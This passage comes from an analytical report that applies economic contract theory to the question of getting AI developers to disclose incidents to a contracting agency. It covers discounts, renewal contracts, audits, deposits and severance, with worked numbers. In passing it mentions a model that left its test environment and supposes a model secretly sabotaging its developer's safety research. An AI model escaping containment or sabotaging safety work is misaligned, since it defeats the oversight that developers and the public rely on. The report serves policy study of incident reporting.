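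The discount should also depend on how much the authority already knows. Kaplow and Shavell recommend a large reduction for someone who confesses while the police have little evidence and a small one if the case is nearly complete. By this standard, a developer that discloses an incident before the victim notices deserves a much larger discount than OpenAI did on 21 July, when Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement.

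Kaplow and Shavell explain why people fail to report. The discount may be too small, people may underestimate the penalty or the chance of getting caught, or they may not know that they broke a rule. Some also know that nobody is likely to catch them, which is probably the most serious difficulty with AI incidents. A developer can often tell whether an incident left traces outside its own servers. If the chance of discovery is 0.1 and the penalty is 40, hiding the incident costs only 4 on average, and the developer will stay silent. A uniform penalty therefore tends to produce reports of incidents that somebody else would probably have discovered, while the agency most needs to hear about the others.

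More audits help only if they find what developers hide. An agency that audits every developer but misses half of the hidden incidents has the same *q* of 0.5 as one that audits half of the developers and misses nothing.

### Paying for early warnings

A report can also warn that something worse is coming. *Is no news bad news?* (Levitt and Snyder, 1997) studies an agent who works on a project and learns privately how likely it is to succeed. The principal would like to know this before the project ends. In the model, reporting affects the agent only through pay. If pay doesn't depend on the report, the agent has no reason to lie, and the principal learns the truth without using a bonus or penalty. This is the case where *c* is zero in the one-period condition. Fixed pay fails with AI incidents because the disclosure cost is positive.

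Even in this model, warnings become expensive once the principal acts on them. If the principal cancels a project after a warning, nobody finds out how it would have ended, so the principal can't use the result to judge how hard the agent worked. A careless agent can then give a warning and collect the same payment as a careful but unlucky one.

Levitt and Snyder's formulas show how much this can cost. Suppose a developer is adapting a model for an agency, which gains 50 if the system works and loses 50 if it fails. Careful work costs the developer 1 and raises the average chance of success from one half to two thirds.[^] The developer then learns this system's actual chance of success and reports it. The developer earns nothing if the system fails, and the agency sets the other payments just high enough to make careful work and honest reporting worthwhile.

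| Agency's policy | Pay if the system succeeds | Pay if the agency cancels after a warning | Agency's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never cancel | 6 | None needed | 12.7 |
| Cancel if the chance of success is below 25% | 7.1 | 1.8 | 14.0 |
| Cancel if the chance of success is below 50% | 12 | 6 | 12.3 |

The payment for a warning has to be between the pay for success and the pay for failure. If it were too low, the developer would keep quiet and hope the project succeeds, and if it were too high, the developer would warn about a sound project. As the agency cancels projects more often, it has to pay more for success to keep careful work worthwhile.

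The agency loses money on average by continuing a project with a 40 percent chance of success, but it still does better to promise in advance to continue, because the promise keeps the developer's pay down. If the developer doesn't believe the promise, it will expect the agency to cancel every project with a chance of success below 50 percent. The agency would then earn 12.3, which is less than the 12.7 it could earn by never asking for warnings. Levitt and Snyder find that a principal who cannot commit may prefer not to ask for warnings.

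An agency can hardly promise to keep using a model after a warning that it might injure people. Suspending the model will often be right, but the agency will then learn less about how careful the developer was, and may have to pay more to encourage care. Levitt and Snyder point out that some responses avoid this problem because they don't change the outcome, such as licensing an alternative technology when a company's own project looks likely to fail. If the danger is small enough, an agency could prepare a backup system while the original model keeps running.

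The one-period contract can produce the same ranking of payments. With a bonus of 5 and a penalty of 10, the developer receives 100 if it has no incident, 95 if it reports one and 90 if the agency catches it hiding one. But in Levitt and Snyder's model everybody eventually sees whether a continued project succeeded or failed, whereas an AI developer that hides an incident may go uncaught and never face the lower payment.

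### Executives who fear for their careers

A contract that makes reporting worthwhile for the developer may still fail if the executives who decide whether to report have more to lose. *The role of the manager's human capital in discretionary disclosure* (Nagar, 1999) considers managers who withhold information because they cannot predict how disclosing it will affect judgments of their ability. *Discussion of The Role of the Manager's Human Capital in Discretionary Disclosure* (1999) explains that Nagar assumes a disclosure prompts the market to gather more information and use it to reassess the manager.

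This can discourage disclosure even when the average reassessment is neutral. Suppose an executive's future earnings are worth $10.4 million if the company says nothing. If it reports an incident, outsiders investigate, and those earnings become worth either $6.4 million or $14.4 million with equal probability. Most people would prefer the certain amount to a gamble with the same average. If the executive's satisfaction rises with the square root of earnings, the gamble is worth only as much as a certain $10 million. An extra payment of about $400,000 for disclosing would make up the difference. A higher salary somewhat reduces the payment needed, because richer people can bear a given risk more easily, but doesn't eliminate it.

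AI incidents probably create a lot of this uncertainty. Dutta and Trueman (2002) study a manager who can prove facts to investors but not what the facts imply for the company's value. Similarly, an AI developer might have logs that prove a model left its test environment but don't show whether the developer's engineers were careless or handled a new problem well. *Voluntary Disclosure and Risk Sharing* (Suijs, 2001) shows that firms may stay silent when they cannot tell how an investor will respond. In some cases, the firms and the investor would all be better off if the investor paid the firms to disclose.

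Severance pay is another possible remedy. Executives may fear losing their jobs if they report an incident, and severance pay would reduce that loss. Unlike salary, it can therefore affect their choice, even though it isn't a reward for reporting. *The Role of Executive Risk-Taking Incentives in Voluntary Disclosure Accuracy* (Baginski, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) compared companies' earnings forecasts with their actual earnings. The same company's forecasts tended to be more accurate when its chief executive was due more severance pay, for both good and bad news. The pattern was similar for stock options that gain value when the share price is volatile.

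Baginski and colleagues say they cannot establish cause and effect. Their evidence is also only loosely relevant to AI incidents, because it concerns earnings forecasts, and a company has to publish its actual earnings soon after a forecast, whatever it predicted. Severance pay raises the same conflict as a bonus, because an executive with less to lose from an incident has less reason to prevent one.

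Reporting laws might make executives more willing to volunteer information. *The role of the manager's human capital in mandatory and voluntary disclosures* (Chen, Lu and Tsay, 2012) extends Nagar's model to include reports that companies must make. These reports already lead investors to look for more information, and managers have more reason to disclose than in the original model. But the paper also finds that full disclosure cannot be an equilibrium when investors have no private information, so a legal duty to report would not necessarily lead executives to disclose everything.

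### How much one period can put at stake

The worst incidents are the hardest to get developers to report with a single year's pay. Suppose reporting an incident would cost the developer 80, and the agency's only penalty for hiding it is to withhold the developer's fee of 100. If the chance of discovery is 0.5, hiding the incident costs the developer 50 on average, so the agency has to add a bonus of 30 for reporting. If the chance is 0.1, hiding costs only 10 on average, and the bonus has to be 70. The developer would then bear just 10 of the 80 that reporting costs, and would have little reason under the contract to prevent the incident.

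The agency could demand damages far above its fee, but a developer with other customers might refuse to sign. The agency could also raise the penalty by offering the prospect of renewal, which would put the developer's continuation value at stake.

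## When does the prospect of renewal make full disclosure pay?

Under a renewal contract, a developer will report an incident if reporting costs no more than its continuation value multiplied by the chance that the agency would discover the concealment. In the running example, a profit of about $420,000 a year is enough to make reporting worthwhile, whereas a contract with only one year's pay at stake needs a fee of at least $2 million. Economists developed this reasoning in the 1980s for workers, borrowers and polluting firms, and its application to AI developers is theoretical. The advantage of renewal shrinks or disappears if the contract has a known end date, if an honest report can end it, or if the incident is severe enough.

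### The renewal condition

As in the one-period example, an incident occurs with probability *p* = 0.2, reporting it costs *c* = 10 (in units of $100,000), and the agency discovers a hidden incident with probability *q* = 0.5. Suppose the contract can now continue from year to year and earns the developer a profit of *R* per year before any disclosure cost. The discount factor is *δ* = 0.9, so a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today. This discount can reflect impatience, the chance that the contract ends for unrelated reasons, or both. The agency ends the contract if it discovers concealment, but never because of a report.

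A developer that always reports earns *R* − *pc* per year on average. If *V* is the value of the contract at the start of a year, then *V* = *R* − *pc* + *δV*, which gives

*V* = (*R* − *pc*)/(1 − *δ*).

When an incident occurs, the developer can pay *c* to report it and keep its continuation value, *δV*. If it hides the incident, it saves *c* but loses *δV* with probability *q*. It therefore reports if

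*c* ≤ *qδV*.

Substituting for *V* gives the smallest yearly profit that makes reporting worthwhile:

*R* = *pc* + *c*(1 − *δ*)/(*qδ*).

With these numbers, *R* is about 4.2. Of this, 2 covers the average cost of reporting, and the other 2.2 is a premium that makes the contract worth keeping.

Renewal doesn't reduce how much the developer must have at stake. At a profit of 4.2, the continuation value is 20, the same as the smallest penalty in the one-period contract. With renewal, that amount comes from many years of profit instead of one year's pay. The two figures aren't perfectly comparable, because a developer that forfeits a year's fee has already paid to provide the service, while one that loses future business avoids the future costs.

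| Chance of discovery | Fee needed with one year at stake | Yearly profit needed with renewal, *δ* = 0.9 | Yearly profit needed with renewal, *δ* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 4.2 | 7 |
| 0.25 | 40 | 6.4 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 13.1 | 27 |
| 0.05 | 200 | 24.2 | 52 |

If the chance of discovery falls to 0.1, the developer needs a profit of about 13.1, or $1.31 million a year. That is still far below 100 but would be a generous margin on a $10 million contract.

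The developer also has less reason to report if it expects to lose the contract anyway. With a profit of 5, it would pay up to 13.5 to avoid the risk of losing the contract. If it thinks the contract has more than about a 26 percent chance of ending this year regardless, that figure drops below 10 and it hides the incident. It might expect a budget cut, or fear that the agency will find out about an earlier incident it hid, so hiding one incident can give it more reason to hide the next.

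A developer usually loses more than the contract when a concealed incident is discovered. If exposure by somebody else would do as much damage as a voluntary report, the profit needed to make disclosure pay falls from 4.2 to 3.1. But when the chance of discovery is 0.1, it falls only from 13.1 to 12, so losses beyond the contract help least with the incidents that are hardest to discover.

Unlike a bonus, renewal doesn't weaken prevention, because the developer still bears the full disclosure cost. But like a one-period penalty, it gives the developer a reason to look for incidents only if the renewal condition also covers incidents the developer didn't know about. With a profit of 6, the developer would then pay up to about $84,000 a year for monitoring that found every incident, but with a profit of 4.2 it would pay nothing, because finding and reporting an incident would cost it as much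 as not knowing about it.

### When the developer can replace the contract

Losing a contract punishes a developer only if the developer can't easily get another one. *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (Shapiro and Stiglitz, 1984) makes this point about jobs. In the model, workers choose whether to work hard, and employers catch only some of those who don't. If fired workers could get an identical job the next day, they would lose nothing by being fired, so everyone would shirk.

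One employer can discourage shirking by paying more than the going wage, which gives its workers something to lose. Every other employer has the same reason to raise wages, and once they all do, the job no longer pays more than others. But higher wages also reduce hiring, and the resulting unemployment makes any job worth keeping. In the model, employers must pay more when shirking is harder to detect, or when workers dislike effort more, care less about the future, or are more likely to leave anyway. The renewal condition has the same structure, with disclosure in place of effort.

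Suppose a developer that loses the agency's contract earns nothing until it finds an equivalent customer. If that takes five years on average, the smallest yearly profit that makes reporting worthwhile rises from 4.2 to 8.2. If it takes two years, the minimum rises to 14.2. Many agencies offering the same generous terms could therefore weaken each other's incentives for reporting, unless they all refused to hire a developer that one of them had caught.

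A worker usually gives up one job to take another, but an AI developer can sell the same model to many customers at once. If the developer could have served both the agency and a new customer, the new customer doesn't make up for losing the agency. This gives the agency more leverage over a developer than an employer has over a worker. The advantage disappears when computing capacity is scarce, because the developer can then sell the agency's share to somebody else and would lose only the extra profit it earned from the agency.

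Shapiro and Stiglitz also assume that all workers are identical, so the next employer learns nothing bad about a worker from a dismissal. Customers would probably learn something bad about an AI developer if its contract were terminated for hiding incidents. If other customers left too, the developer could lose much more than one contract, so the agency could pay a smaller premium.

### When everybody knows the end date

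In the last year of a fixed contract, a developer has no future profit to lose, so it hides any incident. A year earlier, it has only one more year of profit to lose, which may not be enough to make it disclose. Economists work backward from the end like this to find when the threat of losing future profit starts to affect behavior.

Suppose the yearly profit is 6, well above the minimum of 4.2. With one further year left, the developer expects to earn 6. With two left, it expects 6 in the next year plus 81 percent of 6 in the year after. The 81 percent is the discount factor of 0.9 multiplied by the 90 percent chance that a developer willing to hide incidents gets through the year without the agency catching it.

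| Further years remaining | Value of those years | Most the developer would pay to report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 18.0 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 20.6 | 9.3 |
| 6 | 22.7 | 10.2 |

Since reporting costs 10, the developer discloses incidents only while at least six further years remain. Under a ten-year contract, it reports incidents in the first four years but not in the last six, when there is about a 74 percent chance of at least one incident. Under a six-year contract, it never reports. A higher profit shortens the silent period but can't eliminate it. If the profit were 10, the developer would report while at least three further years remained, and if it were 20, while at least two did.

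Even this result depends on the agency's commitment to keep paying through the final six years, when the developer no longer reports incidents. If the agency would rather leave once reporting stops, it will leave six years before the official end. The developer can foresee that, so the earlier date becomes the real end date. The same reasoning then applies to that date and to each earlier one, so disclosure fails from the start.

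One remedy is an open-ended contract. Suppose the developer doesn't discount the future and earns 6 a year. It reports incidents for only the first six years of a contract that lasts exactly ten, but it reports them every year under a contract with a 10 percent chance of ending after each year, which also lasts ten years on average. The end has to come without warning, because a year's notice creates a final year in which the developer has nothing to lose. A sudden end could be difficult for a hospital that needs time to switch to another model.

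The agency could instead promise a final payment if it has found no concealment. A payment of about 22.2 one year after the contract ends would be worth 20 to the developer during the contract's last year, just enough to make reporting worthwhile. If the yearly profit is at least 4.2, the payment also restores the incentive to report in every earlier year. The delay gives the agency an extra year to find hidden incidents.

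A deposit works in a similar way but uses the developer's money. If the developer put down 20 at the start, earned a fair rate of interest on it and forfeited it when caught, the agency would not need to offer a premium. A yearly profit of 2 would cover the average cost of reporting. Shapiro and Stiglitz doubt that workers have enough money for such deposits, but a developer with annual revenue above $500 million could easily afford $2 million.

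Their more serious objection is that an employer who holds the deposit gains by falsely accusing the worker. Deferred pay creates the same temptation, because the employer can fire workers just before their higher pay begins. A reputation for honesty might restrain the employer, but job seekers often can't tell whether earlier dismissals were fair. An agency could reduce the temptation by having a neutral party hold the deposit and send any forfeited money to someone else. This arrangement still requires evidence of concealment that an outsider can check, such as a victim's server logs.

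The agency could also build up a deposit by holding back some of the developer's pay, but the developer would then have little to lose in the early years. Akerlof and Katz study employment contracts without explicit deposits and find that, in several simplified cases, paying a wage premium is cheaper than accepting shirking early on.

Audits that reach back into earlier years would also give a developer more to lose by hiding incidents. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, describe a 1993 experiment in which Alm and colleagues compared two ways of following up when an audit caught someone cheating. Auditing earlier years produced more compliance than auditing later ones, because people who faced only later audits could cheat until they were caught and then comply for the next two periods. Cason and Gangadharan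 point out that auditors can't check past emissions this way. If a contract required an AI developer to keep tamper-resistant logs, though, auditors could check its past incidents.

### When a report can end the contract

So far the agency has never ended the contract because of an honest report. Now suppose that it does so with probability *s*. Reporting preserves the continuation value with probability 1 − *s*, while hiding preserves it with probability 1 − *q*. The developer reports only if

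*c* ≤ (*q* − *s*)*δV*.

If *s* is at least as large as *q*, the right side is zero or negative, and no profit is high enough to make disclosure pay. Reporting the incident would put the contract at at least as much risk as hiding it, and would also cost 10.

A smaller risk also does damage. It reduces the difference between reporting and hiding, and it makes the contract less valuable because even an honest developer will eventually lose it. With a chance of discovery of 0.5, the necessary profit rises as follows:

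| Chance that a report ends the contract | Smallest yearly profit that makes reporting worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 |
| 0.25 | 8.4 |
| 0.4 | 21.1 |
| 0.5 or more | No profit is enough |

When the chance of discovery is only 0.1, an agency that ended the contract after one in ten honest reports would remove the incentive completely. The incentive depends on the developer's own estimate of *s*, which is probably highest for the incidents that would cause the most public anger. If those incidents also leave few traces outside the developer's servers, *s* can easily exceed *q*.

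A temporary suspension does much less harm to the incentive to report. If every report led to a suspension that cost the developer 5, reporting would cost it 15 in total, and the smallest profit sufficient for full disclosure would be 6.3. The agency can therefore take a dangerous model out of use and still receive reports, provided the developer expects the relationship to continue.

Termination has a different role in *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting* (Bolton and Scharfstein, 1990), where investors commit to stop funding a firm if it performs poorly, which gives managers better incentives. Bolton (2014) explains in *Corporate Finance, Incomplete Contracts, and Corporate Control* that only the firm knows its earnings. A firm that has done well will admit it and repay its old loans if it needs new loans to stay in business.

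Suppose a bank lends a firm $10 million in each of two years, and the firm earns either $40 million or $5 million each year with equal probability. With only one year, the firm would always claim to have earned $5 million, and the bank would lose half its loan. But the bank can promise a second loan if the firm repays $21 million on the first. A successful firm then keeps $19 million and expects another $17.5 million on average from the second year. If it lied, it would keep $35 million and get no second loan, so it repays. The bank knows it will lose $5 million on the second loan, because it has no third loan to withhold if the firm lies. Over both years it makes an average profit of $500,000, but only because it commits in advance to a second loan that it would later prefer not to make.

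This bank also cuts off a firm that truly earned only $5 million, because it can't distinguish an unlucky firm from a dishonest one. A disclosure contract instead has to protect the developer that reports bad news. An agency that copied the bank's rule would end the contract after every year without a report, even though four years in five have no incident. The developer might then stage a minor incident to have something to disclose. To avoid this, the agency needs some independent evidence of concealment, which is why *q* matters so much in the renewal condition.

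Bolton and Scharfstein also find that a firm's rivals may try to make it perform badly so that investors stop funding it. A renewal contract gives rivals less reason to cause incidents, because an incident the developer reports doesn't end the contract. But a rival could still gain by fabricating evidence of concealment.

### Stricter audits instead of termination

An agency that depends on an AI model might want a milder penalty than termination, but cutting the developer's fee could discourage disclosure. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's economic model, employers fire shirkers instead of cutting their wages because a worker on a lower wage would shirk again. Similarly, a developer that earns just enough profit to make reporting worthwhile would start hiding incidents after a permanent fee cut.

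Winston Harrington's 1988 model uses heavier monitoring as the penalty. It offers an explanation for why many firms obey environmental rules even though inspections are rare and fines are small. As Cason and Gangadharan describe it, the regulator divides firms into a good group, with few inspections and low fines, and a bad group, with more inspections and higher fines. A firm caught breaking the rules moves to the bad group, and it has a chance to return if an inspection there finds it complying.

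Cason and Gangadharan's experiment shows how the prospect of returning to the good group adds to the effect of a fine. In the bad group, the chance of inspection was 50 percent and the fine was 300, so breaking the rules cost an average of 150 per period. In one version, complying cost 200, so a firm that considered only the current period would break the rules. But if a clean inspection gives a firm a 90 percent chance of returning to the good group, complying until it returns costs about 877 over the long run, compared with 1,500 for never complying. If the chance of returning is only 10 percent, complying costs about 1,737, so the firm is better off breaking the rules. Likewise, a developer on probation needs a realistic chance of returning to good standing.

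In the model, firms with moderate compliance costs comply while they are in the bad group and break the rules as soon as they return to the good one. With a compliance cost of 200 and a 90 percent chance of returning, a firm following the most profitable policy would break the rules about 69 percent of the time. An agency that rewarded honest developers with much lighter audits could therefore encourage them to start hiding incidents.

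The experiment tested these predictions on 114 undergraduates, who each made 61 decisions for money. After each period there was a 90 percent chance of another, which created the same discount factor of 0.9. The results for the bad group were less clear-cut than the theory:

| Cost of complying | Chance of returning after a clean inspection | Predicted violations | Observed violations |
|---|---|---|---|
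| 100 | 90% | 0% | 18% |
| 100 | 10% | 0% | 22% |
| 200 | 90% | 0% | 37% |
| 200 | 10% | 100% | 49% |
| 375 | 90% | 100% | 64% |
| 375 | 10% | 100% | 81% |

The students broke the rules more often when complying cost more and when they had less chance of returning, but they didn't switch suddenly from always complying to never complying. Cason and Gangadharan explain this with a model in which people make fewer mistakes when mistakes are more expensive. In that model, someone who would gain equally from two choices picks each half the time. If developers behave the same way, a profit of exactly 4.2 would lead them to hide about half of their incidents, so an agency should pay comfortably more. But companies may calculate more carefully than students earning about $13 each, and these students were deciding whether to obey a rule, not whether to reveal bad news.

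Another explanation for why firms comply is *regulatory dealing*, in which regulators tolerate some violations to obtain more compliance elsewhere. Gray and Shadbegian (2005) note that researchers outside economics emphasize social norms and corporate culture. High compliance in other industries therefore doesn't prove that the threat of stricter treatment causes it.

Harrington's result also depends on the regulator knowing each firm's compliance costs. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, shows that the result may not hold when those costs are private information. AI developers probably know much more than an agency about what a given report would cost them, and that cost can vary widely between incidents.

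### Why the costliest incidents stay hidden

In his review of environmental enforcement, Heyes (1998) explains that when firms all face the same expected penalty, only those with low enough compliance costs comply. The same reasoning applies to different incidents at one developer. The developer reports an incident if its disclosure cost is below *qδV* and hides it otherwise, so the incidents with the highest disclosure costs are the first ones it conceals.

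Suppose 60 percent of incidents are minor and cost 2 to report, 30 percent are moderate and cost 12, and 10 percent are severe and cost 52. The average cost is still 10. With a yearly profit of 6, the cutoff is about 20.8, which allows for the chance that the developer will lose the contract by hiding a severe incident.

| Kind of incident | Share of incidents | Cost of reporting | What the developer does |
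|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 60% | 2 | Reports |
| Moderate | 30% | 12 | Reports |
| Severe | 10% | 52 | Hides |

The developer reports 90 percent of its incidents, but the hidden 10 percent account for more than half of the total disclosure cost, and probably for a large share of the danger if the most damaging incidents are also the most costly to report. This developer has a severe incident only once every 50 years on average, so it could report everything for decades and earn an excellent disclosure rating before it faced an incident it would hide.

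Official compliance figures can also be falsely reassuring. Heyes points out that when a regulator says 70 percent of firms comply, it means only that inspectors have not established a violation at those firms. Similarly, a developer may have hidden an incident even if the agency has never caught it doing so.

If some incidents are easier to discover than others, the developer's decision depends on the disclosure cost divided by the chance of discovery. A severe incident that injures a customer may be hard to hide, so the developer may report it even though the report is expensive. If a model secretly sabotages its developer's own safety research, there might be no outside victim, and the incident would be much easier to conceal. Even if discovery were certain, the threat of losing the contract could not by itself make a report that costs 52 worthwhile, because the continuation value in this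 example is about 42.

The agency could get the developer to report severe incidents by raising its yearly profit from 6 to about 13.6. That would cost an extra $756,000 a year for one additional report every 50 years. A bonus of about 31.2 for reporting a severe incident would have the same effect and cost an average of $62,000 a year.

This bonus would not weaken prevention compared with the original contract. After the bonus, reporting a severe incident would cost the developer 20.8, the same as its expected loss from hiding one. Raising the profit to 13.6 instead would give it more reason to prevent severe incidents, because it would then report them and bear the full cost of 52. As in the one-period contract, though, the agency would need its own way to judge severity before it could set the bonus.

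## What does the theory of optimal long-term contracts add?

The renewal condition applies to one simple contract, in which a developer earns the same profit every year until the agency catches it hiding something. Economists have also studied which contract a principal would choose if it could freely vary pay, audits and termination. In most of these models, the agent discloses everything, usually because the principal treats it better when it discloses bad news than when it stays silent. But the principal has to keep its promises, and it needs some sign of trouble besides the agent's reports. Only one of the models is about AI, and it concerns service quality, not incidents.

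### Paying managers for proof of bad luck

*Voluntary Disclosure, Moral Hazard, and Default Risk* (Fu and Trigilia, 2024) studies a manager who runs a firm for outside investors over many periods. A working paper of the same title (Fu and Trigilia, 2019) sets out the model in full.

Each period, the firm earns a high or a low amount, and only the manager sees which. The manager can report a high result as a low one and divert the difference. Sometimes the manager receives evidence that the result will be low because of bad luck. The manager can hide this evidence but can't forge it. As in Dye's model, investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding evidence or has none.

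Before the firm starts, the investors commit to a contract that sets pay and the chance of closure according to what the manager reports and proves. The manager has no money to pay fines, so the harshest penalty is to close the firm, which wastes its future earnings.

Evidence that a bad year was bad luck is worthless to investors if the firm operates for only one period. Suppose a good year brings in $10 million and a bad year $2 million, and a manager who diverts the difference gets a private benefit of $4 million. To deter diversion, the investors have to pay the manager at least $4 million more for a good year than for an unexplained bad one. They can do this most cheaply by paying $4 million for a good year and nothing for a bad one. If the manager proves that a bad year was bad luck, the investors have no reason to pay more, because the year is over and the payment wouldn't change any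 decision.

With a second year, the investors can threaten to close the firm after a bad first year. This makes honesty cheaper to buy, since a manager who diverts money would also lose the second year's pay. But closing a firm that was merely unlucky wastes its second year. Evidence allows the investors to close the firm only after a bad year that the manager can't explain. The paper's formulas give these results for two firms:

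| Chance of a good year | Evidence available | Chance of closure | Manager's average pay | Investors' average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Never | 25% | $3.0 million | $11.0 million |
| 75% | 80% of the time | 5% | $3.6 million | $12.0 million |
| 50% | Never | 0% | $4.0 million | $8.0 million |
| 50% | 80% of the time | 10% | $2.8 million | $8.6 million |

Everybody gains at the more profitable firm. At the less profitable one, bad years are so common that, without evidence, the investors would rather motivate the manager with higher pay than with the threat of closure. Evidence makes the threat worth using, so they switch to it and cut the manager's pay. The investors gain $0.6 million, but the manager loses $1.2 million. A developer with a weak business might therefore reject a contract that rewards disclosure, even if the agency would benefit from it.

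### How the reward works over many years

When the firm has no fixed end date, the manager's continuation value works like a running score. It rises after a good result, falls after an unexplained bad one, and usually stays the same after a bad one the manager can explain. If it falls low enough, the investors may close the firm.

Take the firm that has a good year half the time, with an interest rate of 10 percent and a manager whose continuation value is $10 million:

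| This year's result | Next year's value if evidence is never available | Next year's value if evidence is available 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Good | $13.2 million | $12.4 million |
| Bad, with proof of bad luck | Not possible | $10.0 million |
| Bad, without proof | $8.8 million | $8.0 million |

A manager who can prove bad luck does better than one who has a bad result and no proof, but both a good result and an unexplained bad one are worth less to the manager than if evidence never existed. The investors have promised the manager $10 million on average, so giving the manager more after proven bad luck leaves less for the other two outcomes. Their values fall by the same amount because the investors must keep a $4.4 million gap between them to prevent diversion.

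Unexplained bad years therefore lead to closure sooner. From a starting point of $10 million, the investors may close the firm after three unexplained bad years in a row, compared with six bad years in a row if evidence never existed. But the chance of three unexplained bad years in a row is only one in 1,000, compared with one in 64 for six bad years in a row.

Fu and Trigilia show that investors could achieve all this with an ordinary credit line. They would waive the interest in any year when the manager proves bad luck. In other years, they would charge more than the usual rate, about 16.7 percent in this example. An agency could similarly hold back part of a developer's fee and release it when the developer explains what went wrong.

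The investors offer better terms because they don't want to close an unlucky firm, not to get the evidence. Disclosure is free in the model, so the manager would reveal evidence for a much smaller reward. With the larger reward, the manager would still disclose if doing so had some cost. In the example, proof is worth about $1.8 million to the manager in today's money, so a one-off cost could be anything below that.

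But the reward shrinks as the manager's record improves. At a continuation value of $20 million, proof is worth only about $300,000, and at the maximum of $22 million it is worth nothing, because the firm is no longer in danger of closure. An AI developer with an excellent record would still lose something by disclosing an incident, so an agency that copied this contract would have to add a separate reward for the developers it trusts most.

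### Optimal pay compared with fixed pay

Many models of disclosure over time take the manager's pay as given and assume that the manager wants the highest possible share price. In Marinovic and Varas's model, for example, such managers delay bad news when penalties are weak. Fu and Trigilia point out that these models produce partial disclosure, whereas their own produces full disclosure of the evidence. They attribute the difference to letting investors design the manager's pay.

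When a manager's pay follows the share price, the market determines how much the manager earns after disclosing nothing. Investors who write the contract can set that amount themselves, and can make it less than the manager would earn by proving bad luck.

The models compared here also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pay. Pay that follows the share price also isn't a flat fee. On a flat salary, Fu and Trigilia's manager would have no reason to hide evidence, because disclosing it is free, but would divert money in every good year. Their result therefore supports rewarding disclosure by contract rather than leaving the reward to the market. The case against a flat fee for AI developers still depends on the disclosure cost.

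Full disclosure in the model also requires three assumptions:

- **The evidence is hard.** A developer that can alter its own logs could invent an excuse for any failure.
- **The investors can commit.** At the more profitable firm, closing after an unexplained bad year costs the investors $5 million that they would expect to earn in the second year. If the manager thinks they will relent, the threat no longer prevents diversion.
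- **The manager's liability is limited.** Closure is necessary only because the manager can't pay a fine. A large AI developer could pay one or put down a deposit, so an agency might not need to threaten termination at all.

Two other differences between AI incidents and the model matter more. The manager's evidence excuses a bad year, while an incident report may show that the developer was at fault. Investors also always know when to ask for an explanation, because they receive less money in a bad year, whereas an agency may not notice an incident that a developer hides. The model therefore fits best when the agency already knows that something went wrong and wants the developer's logs and root-cause analysis.

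### Rewards that fall until the next inspection

Wang, Sun and de Véricourt (2016), in *Inducing Environmental Disclosures*, study a hazard, such as a leak, that occurs at a random time and that only the firm knows about. The regulator, who is the principal, can pay for an inspection. If the inspection finds the hazard, the regulator fines the firm and orders a cleanup. The regulator can also reward the firm for disclosing the hazard, with a subsidy or a reduced fine.

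Under the cheapest policy for society, the regulator inspects on a fixed schedule. The reward for disclosure is highest just after an inspection and falls until the next one. If that inspection finds nothing, the reward returns to its highest level and the cycle repeats.

Suppose an AI developer saves $100,000 for each month it hides an incident, and the agency audits it once a year. The reward for reporting an incident starts at $1.2 million and falls by $100,000 a month, reaching zero at the audit. A developer that has an incident after three months would receive $900,000 by reporting it immediately. If it waited a month, it would save $100,000 but its reward would fall by the same amount, so a slightly steeper decline would make immediate reporting the better choice. With a constant reward of $900,000, the developer would do best to wait until just before the audit to report.

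In ESMT Berlin's *How to make firms disclose environmental violations* (2018), Peng Sun, one of the researchers, said he had not seen a program that combined inspections and rewards in this way. The article says the model covers hazards beyond the firm's control, such as equipment malfunctions. The regulator in the model therefore doesn't have to worry that generous rewards will make firms careless, but an agency handling AI incidents would, especially just after an audit, when the reward is highest.

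In the model, a regulator should also inspect more often when the penalty for hiding a hazard is higher. A higher penalty makes each inspection a stronger threat, which may let the regulator spend less on rewards.

### When the agent can defeat an audit

In *Audit and Remediation Strategies in the Presence of Evasion Capabilities*, Wang, de Véricourt and Sun (2024) model an agent that can pay to make audits less effective. They prove that the principal should still get the agent to disclose a problem as soon as it occurs, and should cover part of the cost of fixing it. Their motivating examples are Volkswagen, which wrote software to cheat emissions tests, and the Quaker Pet Group, a Walmart supplier that falsified order forms to hide a factory that would have failed inspection.

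The cost of evasion limits how much of the repair bill the developer will pay. Suppose it costs $1 million to fix an incident and $300,000 to falsify the logs so well that no audit would detect it. The agency can't make the developer pay more than $300,000 toward the repair, because the developer would falsify the logs instead. The agency therefore has to contribute at least $700,000. It can shift more of the cost to the developer by making logs harder to falsify.

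This limit also changes the timing of audits. The developer's share of the repair cost rises over time, which gives it a reason to report early. Once its share reaches $300,000 and can't rise further, the agency needs another way to discourage waiting, so it audits at a random time. A fixed schedule is best only when evasion is expensive and unreliable and the developer can't afford to fix the problem alone. The general structure holds even when a third party might discover the problem or the developer might not know about it, both of which can happen with AI incidents.

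Neither of these models uses termination. But Wang and colleagues mention that Levi's ends its contract with a supplier it catches hiding a problem, whereas if the supplier discloses the problem, Levi's works with it on a solution. These are essentially the terms of a renewal contract.

### Paying an honest agent to leave

*Dynamic contracting under soft information* (Roger, 2019) shows how to keep an agent honest even when it is about to lose its position. The principal never sees how a project is going and relies on continuous reports that the agent can falsify. The principal audits at random, more often when the reported results are better, and dismisses the agent without pay if it is caught lying.

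Suppose, to simplify, that the agent would gain $1 million from a lie and has a 10 percent chance of facing an audit. The agent tells the truth only if its continuation value is at least $10 million. Poor results reduce that value even when the agent reports them honestly. To prevent lying, the principal therefore ends the relationship when the value falls to $10 million and pays the agent that amount to leave. If the chance of an audit were 20 percent, the relationship could continue until the value fell to $5 million, so more audits cost money but keep a worthwhile project going longer.

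The same idea can repair a renewal contract that an honest report might end. Suppose a report ends the contract with probability *s*, and the agency then makes a payment *S*. The developer then reports if

*c* ≤ *qδV* − *s*(*δV* − *S*).

If *S* equals the continuation value *δV*, the last term disappears and the original condition returns. In the running example, with a severance payment of $2 million, a yearly profit of $420,000 would again be enough, no matter how often reports lead to termination.

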